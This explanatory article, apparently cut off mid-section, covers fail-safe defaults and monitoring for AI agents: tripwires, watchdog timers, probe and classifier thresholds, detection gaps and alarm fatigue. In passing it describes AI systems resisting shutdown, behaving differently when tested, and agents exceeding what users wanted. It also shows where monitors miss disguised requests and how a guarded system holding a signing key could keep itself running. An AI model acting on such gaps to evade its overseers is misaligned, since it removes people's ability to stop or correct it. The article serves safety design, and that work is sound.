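# Fail-safe defaults for advanced AI and whether capable systems can defeat them

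## What a fail-safe default is and what it takes for granted

A fail-safe default is the state or policy that a system enters automatically when a monitor detects a fault or stops reporting. The idea comes from engineering, where trains and chemical plants have long had such defaults. Since the early 2010s, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that AI systems should likewise stop, do nothing or switch to more cautious behaviour when something seems to have gone wrong. Such a default is attractive because nobody has to diagnose the fault correctly at the moment of danger. But it relies on assumptions, and one that engineers usually take for granted is doubtful for an AI system more capable than its monitors.

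The railway air brake is an example. In the simplest version, the driver braked by sending compressed air down a pipe to the wheels, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse, who first patented an air brake in 1869, later reversed this. In his reversed design, each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. When a hose bursts or two cars come apart, the pressure falls, a valve on each car opens, and air from the car's tank applies the brakes, stopping the train.

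### Trigger, switch and fallback

A fail-safe default has three parts. The trigger is the measurement and threshold that determine when the default acts, which on a train is a certain fall in pipe pressure. The switch is the mechanism that takes the system out of normal operation, which on a train is the valve that lets air into the brakes. The fallback is what the system does afterwards, which for a train is to stand still.

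*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the same arrangement in industrial plants. Sensors detect that a process has gone past a set point, logic determines the response, and actuators such as valves bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers call this sequence a trip. The guidance recommends Westinghouse's principle for the actuators, which should move to the tripped position if they lose signal or power. For example, a valve that power holds open against a spring closes when the power fails. The guidance also warns that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip.

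In an AI version, a company might let an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, work on its servers. A second program scores each action the agent proposes, and the score and its cut-off are the trigger. The switch is a gateway that can revoke the agent's access. The fallback may be inaction, full shutdown, handover to a human, or a cautious policy that stays close to a trusted pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. If the scoring program cannot complete its check, the arrangement fails closed if the gateway blocks the action and fails open if the gateway lets it through. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires although nothing dangerous is happening.

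The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire on 11 December 2005 began with a stuck gauge. COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, reports that petrol had been flowing into Tank 912, which held six million litres, since 18:50 the previous evening. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the control-room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The staff relied on alarms, but none of the gauge's three alarms could sound because they all depended on that reading.

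A separate device higher in the tank, the "independent high-level switch", should have caught the error. It was meant to detect petrol at a level it should never reach and trigger the closing of valves on the incoming pipelines. It detected nothing because a lever on the device needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the installers had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. The valves therefore received no command to close, and the system never reached its fallback state, a sealed tank with no more petrol coming in. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

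A flat reading while the tank was still filling was a sign of trouble, but neither safeguard responded to it. Both were tripwires, which stop a system when a particular condition occurs, such as petrol reaching a sensor or a program opening a forbidden file. A dead-man's switch stops the system when an expected signal, usually from a human, ceases, as when someone lets go of the lever on a lawnmower. A watchdog applies similar logic between machines, using a separate timer or monitor that acts if the system fails to report in time.

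A tripwire and a dead-man's switch differ most when the safeguard itself breaks. A broken tripwire is silent, but so is a working one on a safe system, so the fault can go unnoticed for months. A dead-man's switch that loses its signal stops the machine, and somebody comes to look. Industrial alarm circuits usually carry a current while all is well for the same reason, so that a cut wire sets off the alarm. Designs like these produce more false alarms.

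### Systems that cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely as a train can, so aviation uses "fail-safe" for a different kind of design. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, tells designers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and requires that such a failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers achieve this partly by duplicating engines and hydraulic systems, and partly by isolating systems so that one failure does not cause another.

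A clearer name for this is fail-operational design. DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, applies the term to a system that can complete a landing after any single component fails beyond a designated point in the approach. The backup can differ from the original system. In one hybrid arrangement, if the automatic landing system fails, the pilot finishes the landing by hand with guidance from a head-up display.

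Many AI systems may resemble the aircraft more than the train, because stopping them suddenly can do harm when other services depend on them. But fail-operational design is demanding because it needs a backup that can do the same job. A trained pilot can take over from an ordinary autopilot, but when an AI system outperforms every human at its task, the obvious substitute is another AI system of similar ability, which may be no easier to trust.

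### The four assumptions

A fail-safe default gives protection only if four things are true:

1. The trigger can detect the danger.
2. The switch works in time.
3. The fallback is safe.
4. The guarded system does not select actions that defeat the trigger, the switch or the fallback.

Detection depends on what the trigger measures. The emergency valves on a train respond to a fast drop in brake-pipe pressure, so a slow leak can drain the pipe without setting them off, as happened in the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster in Quebec. HSE advises engineers to measure a failure as directly as they can. In a chemical reactor that needs constant stirring, they should monitor the torque on the stirrer rather than the speed of its shaft, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns.

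A fail-safe acts in time only if the delays in sensing, deciding and acting add up to less than the time between crossing the threshold and the harm. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refinery trade magazine, describes steam pipes at a British refinery that had to stay below 280°C, downstream of new pipework rated for 480°C. If the cooling spray failed, a high-temperature trip would close a valve and isolate the affected unit. But temperature sensors react slowly, and the steam can keep getting hotter before the trip detects it. A lower threshold allows more time but causes more false alarms. These are expensive, according to PTQ, because a plant may take a long time to restart and its ordinary control system might have recovered unaided.

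Whether the fallback is safe depends on the system's state when the switch acts. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still reach a safe outcome. For some plants, cutting the power is enough in almost any state. Others need continued action, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that halts a reaction, so a fallback that only cuts the power would be hazardous.

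The remaining assumption is that the plant does not choose its behaviour in response to the safeguard. A leaking hose, for example, does not adjust its rate to stay below the valve's threshold. Engineering guidance rarely mentions this assumption, because machines satisfy it without any effort by the designer. HSE has engineers plan for random faults (a part wears out), systematic faults (the design or the software is wrong) and common-mode faults (one cause, such as a power cut, disables several safeguards together), none of which involves a plant adapting to its safeguard.

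Many safety calculations assume that safeguards fail independently. Suppose one safeguard fails on one demand in ten and another on one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together on one demand in a thousand. Engineers work to keep failures independent by using separate cables and different technologies. But the calculation may not hold for a system that selects its actions, because the system may be able to find an action that neither safeguard stops. Failure rates measured over random faults provide little information about whether it can. A strategic failure is one that occurs because the system selects actions the safeguard does not stop.

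Industry has experienced strategic failures planned by human attackers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers in 2017 tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The fail-safe shut the plant down safely, but this was partly luck, because it happened only after bugs in the attackers' software caused an anomaly that the safety controllers detected.

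An advanced AI might itself find a way around the safeguard, even if it isn't hostile. An agent that searches widely for ways to finish a task will tend to settle on routes that nothing blocks, including dangerous ones that the monitor overlooks. Testing is also harder if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it may then behave differently in the test than in use.

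*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) notes that there is already some experimental support for the idea that AI systems resist shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) plans separately for adversarial behaviour, such as attempts at self-preservation, and for what it calls emergent autonomous dynamics, in which deeply entrenched systems produce effects that look adversarial but come from complexity alone. Responders may struggle to tell the two apart during an incident.

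In remarks reported by The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, objected to descriptions of models that "escape" or "lie". He attributed recent security incidents to poor engineering of the environments meant to confine the models. He may well be right about the incidents, but his objection removes less of the problem than it seems to, because the assumption behind a fail-safe default concerns which actions a system selects, regardless of what, if anything, it intends. Poorly engineered confinement is also most dangerous when the system is good at finding gaps.

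### From confined oracles to the kill switch

People have doubted that assumption since the first proposals. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, published in 2013, examined "oracles", AI systems that would be physically confined and only answer questions. Besides confinement and ways to shape the oracle's motives, it discussed "checks and balances" that would catch the early stages of dangerous behaviour, after which the operators would presumably terminate the system. One check, effectively a tripwire, was to leave something valuable where the oracle was forbidden to go and see whether it went there. Armstrong thought this useful early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap. He had more confidence in crude physical barriers, because an oracle might hack a sophisticated lock but, without limbs,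 could not break down a wall.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) defined tripwires as systems that monitor a running artificial general intelligence and shut it down if they detect an anomaly. An existing model was intrusion detection in computer security, which reports code running where it should not. The paper raised two problems that remain current. An AI that can read its own memory might study the tripwires and find ways around them, and developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to produce false alarms. People at chemical plants can also ignore or disable protective systems, and HSE expects plants to authorise, record and review every override.

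Later work considered AI spread across the world's computers rather than confined to a single machine. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) described shutdown as relatively straightforward as long as AI systems stay inside data centres, but said it may not be technically feasible once a system has spread to personal computers.

The subject drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that "kill switches" might need to be mandatory. An Anthropic researcher had resigned citing existential risk, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill to require kill switches. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* defines the phrase as a catch-all for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted actions by AI agents, from unplugging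 a server to building restraints into a chip.

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall (2026) put that question to several specialists. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation called a local cutoff technically trivial and a global one almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that every data-centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected that it remains unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

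Nitzberg's chip is a fail-safe default in the full sense because it is a dead-man's switch, whereas a cable that somebody has to decide to unplug is only a manual switch. In industrial safety, HSE typically assumes that even in a well-designed plant, an operator who must act on demand will fail to do so correctly one time in ten.

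## How a monitor decides that something is wrong

The chip that Nitzberg proposed would stop when an expected message failed to arrive, which is easy to detect. Most triggers for AI systems must detect dangerous behaviour, which is harder because almost all of the behaviour they monitor is harmless. The designer has to choose a numerical measure of "something is wrong" and decide how high it must be before the system stops.

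### From measurement to alarm

A monitor starts from a measurement, which might be a camera image, a command that an agent proposes to run, or the values inside a neural network. A formula or a trained model converts the measurement into a score that is higher for more suspicious measurements. The designer sets a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm, which may block one action, call a person or trigger the whole fail-safe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind at Google DeepMind that computes a score from the model's internal state while the model processes a user's prompt. If the score passes the threshold, the system can take a protective measure instead of continuing its answer.

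Such a monitor can make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Researchers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because it involves no threshold, it can mislead anyone who has to run an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tried to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in material it had just read. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent followed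 the instructions at least once in ten attempts.

A strict threshold must be higher than nearly all the harmless scores, so a few harmless cases with very high scores can push it above the scores of the dangerous cases while hardly changing the AUROC. Thresholds also transferred badly to new cases. Gao set some of them for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, but the actual rates were between 18.7% and 20%.

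It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is measured per step or per task, because an agent may take many steps to finish a task and a single false alarm can interrupt the whole task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% over ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

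An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input differs from the system's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) relates this to the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers have argued that the system is safe. A Chinese road sign lies outside the domain of a self-driving car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the car may fail to recognise the sign if the training images included too few examples. Ideally, a detector would flag both signs.

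Many detectors reuse an existing classifier. Some measure how far the classifier's features for an image lie from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. For features x, the squared distance is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training features. Other detectors flag an input when even the classifier's most probable label has a low probability.

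Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance-based nor confidence-based detectors measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A large distance means that the input's features are unusual, and low confidence means that the classifier cannot decide between its labels. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. The distance-based detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Confidence can fail too, because a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence and a blurry cat with low confidence. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

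Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has theoretical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones in all circumstances, if learning means approaching the best achievable error as examples accumulate. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be of either kind. The best place to draw the line then depends on where the unfamiliar inputs fall, which the training data don't show.

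*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that an algorithm can fail to learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones even when the two don't overlap, however many familiar examples it collects. Infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs fit any finite set of examples.

The positive results need further assumptions. Suppose the designer knows that every unfamiliar input lies more than a certain distance from all familiar ones. The monitor can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, since none can be that close, and its false alarms dwindle as training examples fill in the familiar region. This can take an enormous number of examples when the inputs have many dimensions.

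Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks often have convenient properties of this sort. An agent's commands are unlikely to have them, since the command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from the command that deletes the real one. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

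Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether those inputs were dangerous. An agent working in an obscure programming language for the first time is far from its training data but may be doing no harm. The detector would also miss dangers that look familiar. Deleting files is routine but occasionally disastrous, and at the Buncefield fuel depot, a stuck gauge showed an ordinary level of petrol while the tank overflowed.

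### Classifiers of harmful text and actions

A classifier of harmful content addresses danger more directly, because its designers train or instruct it to recognise particular kinds of harm. It can still mistake difficult material for dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters that block harmful answers from language models, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of those in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that a monitor much weaker than the model it guards will struggle to judge the model's most advanced work.

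Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks riskier commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway the result with a persuasive justification. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

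On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the false alarm rate was 8.5% with the first stage alone and 0.4% with both stages. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the risky operation but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. Dangerous conduct can look ordinary in such cases because the agent is trying to help and its command is a plausible way to do the job.

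Miss rates depend heavily on how closely the danger resembles normal work. The same classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data outside the company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it missed 11% in later tests with plainly dangerous commands. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which permitted and forbidden targets were side by side, and the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. That result is second-hand and rests on 253 actions, so the exact figure deserves little weight. A designer who quotes one miss rate for a classifier should also describe the test cases.

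### Readings of internal activations

Activations are the values that a neural network computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. It adds very little compute, because the guarded model computes the activations anyway.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The one they selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. It missed 8.6% of attack requests when they were short, 26% when they built up over several turns of conversation, and 42% when another model had rewritten them to look innocent. The full language models they tested as monitors had similar trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of the harmless security questions.

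A probe's accuracy can depend as much on how it combines its scores as on what it measures. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of attack requests buried in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. The selected probe averaged over short windows and used the highest of those averages, and it missed 3%.

These probes need labelled examples of the harm. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without them, by learning what a model's activations look like when it behaves normally and flagging departures. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to behave in two ways. The models answered as well as they could when a prompt named a character modelled on "Alice", and used a faulty rule of thumb when it named one modelled on "Bob".

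The detectors were trained on easy questions from the Alice group. One type recorded the mean and spread of the activations and scored new, harder questions by the Mahalanobis distance of their activations from that mean. Results varied widely but were generally better on arithmetic. For one of the two models, the average AUROC on other subjects stayed below 0.8 and was often close to chance. The detectors did better on most tasks in an earlier version of the data, which had only one Alice and one Bob. Some of that success probably came from recognising the name instead of the faulty reasoning, which is the same mistake as treating any unfamiliar input as dangerous.

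Newer methods do better on some tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how well a set of trusted examples can account for a model's output and flags outputs that they explain poorly. The method was tested on image models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted and that a particular input triggers. It averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of defence, against 0.83 for the next best method. However, a planted backdoor is a fairly distinct target, and training can also teach a model to hide what a monitor reads.

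### Rare dangers and the choice of threshold

Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A million actions will include about 10 dangerous ones, and the monitor will catch nearly all of them. It will also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,990. So only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though both error rates are low.

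If a fraction p of actions is dangerous, the monitor catches a fraction c of those, and its false-alarm rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). When dangerous actions are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the fraction caught. Catching every dangerous action would leave the share at about 1%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to about 9%.

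The table shows how raising the threshold changes the monitor's results for the same million actions, assuming that scores for harmless and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Miss rate | Dangerous actions caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 1% |
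| 0.01% | 100 | 4.5% | 9.6 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 12.5% | 8.8 | 47% |

The table is optimistic because its imaginary monitor has an AUROC above 0.9999. If Claude Code's two-stage classifier kept its measured error rates on the same million actions, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms and catch about 8 dangerous actions, so roughly one alarm in 500 would be real.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. When 1% of alarms are real, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if preventing one dangerous action matters more than avoiding about 100 needless stops. In Claude Code a false alarm does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to proceed. Needlessly shutting down a service that thousands of people use would do far more. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times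 the weight of misses. A designer who fears a catastrophe might reverse those weights, and would also want the alarm to come early enough for the switch to work.

A second check can improve the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, because the first monitor can then flag more exchanges without stopping them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran this arrangement for a month on live traffic to an Anthropic model. A probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier that uses more compute. The combined system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so false alarms affected at most one exchange in 2,000. But the classifier can't catch a dangerous exchange that the probe fails to pass on.

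Low error rates are also hard to verify. If a designer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless test cases, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao uses this to show that a designer needs at least 59 independent cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. The same formula gives nearly 3,000 cases for a limit of 0.1%, and all of them must come from the conditions in which the monitor will work. One of Gao's tests had only 23 suitable cases, so the procedure set no threshold. Miss rates are even harder to verify because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, collecting 100 examples takes about ten million real actions.

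### When the baseline moves

A threshold is set for particular conditions, and those conditions change. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and more fog than the designers expected. Each day's change may be too small to notice, but over months the scores of harmless cases can rise until false alarms become common, or the scores of dangerous cases can fall below the threshold.

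Replacing the guarded model can move the baseline all at once. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds for 1% false alarms, then swapped in updated versions of the underlying models without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, never changed by more than 0.0058. An update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but it can push many harmless prompts over the threshold.

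An operator who has kept a set of harmless prompts can fix this fairly easily by running them through the updated model, counting how many now exceed the threshold, and adjusting the threshold accordingly. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Automatic recalibration from recent traffic is riskier. It would correct for a worn sensor, but it would also mask a slow decline in the system's conduct, because each month's behaviour would become the standard for the next. A fixed reference set that people have checked avoids this, although it gradually becomes less representative of current use.

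### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop examining them. Claude Code is a documented case from the software industry, although it involves requests for approval rather than alarms. By default, the agent used to ask its user before running a command, and nearly all of these commands were harmless. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, users were approving 97% of the requests.

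To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

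Many users had also loosened the checks. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* had predicted that developers would do much the same with tripwires. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off altogether.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so people guarding their own work may do better than 13.6%. The fall within sessions is stronger evidence, though ordinary tiredness could explain part of it. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, but only 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans just because they were unhelpful, but the difference suggests that people still pay attention when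 a question comes rarely and seems worth answering.

Anthropic's solution removes the tired reviewer from most decisions, so when the classifier misses something, there is usually nobody else to catch it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

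## How watchdog timers and dead-man's switches stop a system

A classifier or probe that crashes or loses its network connection does not raise an alarm. Watchdogs and dead-man's switches handle this failure because they stop the system when they stop receiving a signal.

### The watchdog's cycle

A watchdog timer counts down and stops the system when it reaches zero, unless something keeps resetting it. In small computers, such as those that control car engines, the timer is usually a separate circuit. The program resets it by writing a particular value to it at regular points as it runs. If the program freezes, it stops resetting the timer, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer.

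NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft depended on a watchdog in July 1997, when its computer began restarting without warning soon after landing. A low-priority weather task was holding a resource that an urgent task needed, and other work kept interrupting the weather task before it could release the resource. When the urgent task missed its deadline, the watchdog restarted the computer. The spacecraft lost some scientific data with each restart, but restarting also let engineers reach it, and they later sent a correction from Earth.

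The same cycle can guard an AI agent that works through a gateway. Suppose a monitor checks the agent's recent actions and sends the gateway an all-clear signal every 15 seconds, and the gateway has a 60-second timer.

1. Each all-clear sets the timer back to 60 seconds.
2. At noon the monitor sends an all-clear and then crashes.
3. The signals due 15, 30 and 45 seconds later do not arrive, and the timer keeps counting.
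4. At 12:01 the timer reaches zero and the gateway revokes the agent's access.

The timeout is longer than the gap between signals because networks sometimes lose messages. If the network loses 1% of signals at random, a 20-second timeout would stop the agent about 58 times a day, because a single lost signal is enough to trigger it. A 60-second timeout would stop the agent about once in six months, because it takes three lost signals in a row. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so long gaps are more common than this calculation suggests.

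A dead-man's switch can follow the same cycle, with a person sending the signal. But some, like the lever on a lawnmower, have no countdown and act immediately.

### Silence and alarms

Stopping on an alarm and stopping on silence cover different faults.

| Fault | Stop on an alarm | Stop on silence |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects danger | Stops at once | Stops when the timer runs out, if the monitor withholds its signal |
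| The monitor crashes | Does not stop | Stops |
| The network fails between monitor and switch | Does not stop | Stops, if the timer and switch are on the agent's side of the break |
| The operator is asleep or absent | Does not stop, if a person has to act on the alarm | Stops, if the operator has to keep confirming |
| The monitor runs but overlooks the danger | Does not stop | Does not stop |
| The timer freezes | Stops as usual | Stops only if access depends on a running timer |

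The two designs work well together. A monitor can send a stop command as soon as it detects danger and send all-clears the rest of the time. The command stops the system without waiting for the timer to run out. If the monitor can no longer send commands, the all-clears also end, and the timer stops the system.

A timer can fail to stop an agent if the network between them breaks. Suppose a company keeps the timer at its head office while the agent runs in a distant data centre. If the connection fails, the timer still reaches zero, but the stop command can't reach the agent, which keeps running. A timer and switch beside the agent would still stop it.

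Stopping when the signal goes silent causes more false alarms and lets anyone who can block the signal shut the system down. Short timeouts are also demanding when a person sends the signal, since confirming every minute means 480 confirmations in an eight-hour shift. The approval habits of Claude Code's users suggest that few of those would involve much thought.

### How many actions can precede the stop

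A timeout limits how long a system can run without supervision, and therefore how much it can do. If the timeout is T seconds and the agent takes r actions a second, it can take up to r × T actions after the last valid signal. With a 60-second timeout and ten actions a second, that is 600 actions.

Two further delays raise the number. The monitor's last all-clear covers only the actions that it had already checked, which may be d seconds behind the agent. Once the timer reaches zero, the switch needs another s seconds to take effect. The number of unchecked actions can therefore reach

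r × (d + T + s).

If checking runs five seconds behind and switching takes two seconds, the limit is 10 × 67 = 670 actions. A hundred copies of the agent in parallel could take 67,000. Commands the agent has already passed to other services may run even later.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) turned this concern into a general requirement that, for any action that matters to safety, oversight must detect a problem and intervene faster than the AI system operates. This was one of the requirements they derived by applying hazard-analysis methods of the kind used in aviation to an imaginary AI company, based on real companies' publications about the coding agents they use internally.

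Their imaginary company would struggle to meet it. They assumed, based on OpenAI's description of its own monitoring, that a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. An agent that took ten actions a second could take 18,000 more in that time. They count a stop command that arrives after the damage as a hazard, even if every component worked. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the company may have taken too long to decide. Because they used public documents rather than operating records, they could identify ways for oversight to fail but not estimate how often these occur.

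If oversight falls behind, Carlucci and colleagues propose that the company slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until the checks catch up. Holding outputs back is particularly useful for irreversible actions. If the gateway releases payments and deletions only after the monitor has checked them, none can go through unchecked, however long the timeout.

A designer could ration actions instead of time. For example, each all-clear might permit 50 more actions, after which the gateway blocks everything until the next all-clear. An agent that became ten times faster could take 6,000 actions within a 60-second timeout, but still only 50 under the ration. Neither method caps harm, though, since deleting one important database may do more damage than 600 routine edits.

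### When the signal continues but its meaning is lost

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train derailed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. It had reached about 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h. A Special Commission of Inquiry led by Peter McInerney found that the driver had suffered a heart attack at the controls.

The train had a dead-man's pedal, which the driver had to hold partly pressed. Releasing it or pushing it all the way down applied the brakes, so the train should have stopped if the driver collapsed. But the weight of the unconscious driver's legs was enough to hold the pedal in the middle range. The inquiry found that this could happen with other heavy drivers, and that the state railway had known of the weakness for years. A guard at the back of the train could also have applied the emergency brake, but did not.

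The pedal was meant to detect when a driver could no longer drive, but it measured only the force of a foot. That force normally changes when a driver is incapacitated, which is why the flawed pedal could stay in use for so long. The inquiry recommended vigilance devices, which prompt the driver to respond if the controls have not moved for a while. The weight of a resting leg doesn't count as a response, although a drowsy driver may learn to respond by habit.

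Programmers can make a similar mistake with watchdogs. If they put the reset instruction in a routine that the hardware runs at fixed intervals, the routine can keep resetting the timer after the main program freezes. The resets then show only that the routine is running. Similarly, a monitor for an AI agent might keep sending regular all-clears after its scoring model has failed, or while it is receiving an empty log.

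The signal is safer if it depends on the work it is meant to confirm. The monitor might send an all-clear only after it has scored the latest batch of actions and flagged a test example planted among them. If it fails to flag the example, it sends nothing and the timer runs out. This catches a monitor that has stopped working, but one that flags the planted examples may still miss a new kind of danger.

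### What signatures and challenges add

An all-clear that travels over a network also needs protection against forgery. With a digital signature, the monitor uses a secret key to compute a code from each message, and the timer checks the code before resetting. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for a new message.

Somebody could still record a genuine all-clear and send it again later. To prevent this, the timer can send a fresh random number, called a challenge, and accept only a signed reply that contains it. An old recording then fails because it contains an old number.

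A challenge can also test whether the sender is working properly. In many car engine controllers, a separate chip sends the main processor a series of questions. The processor can answer them correctly only if its calculations are right and it is running its safety checks. If the answers are wrong or late, the chip can disable the throttle.

A valid reply proves only that something with access to the key answered recently, not that the answer was sound. A monitor that overlooks a dangerous action will sign an all-clear for it, and so will an operator who approves everything. The key must also be kept from the guarded system, which could use it to keep itself running indefinitely. Storing the key in a separate device makes it harder to copy, but the device may still sign whatever its connected computer submits.

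Requiring two people to sign protects against one of them making a mistake or acting under pressure. It also means the system stops if either one is absent.

### Where a stop can sit

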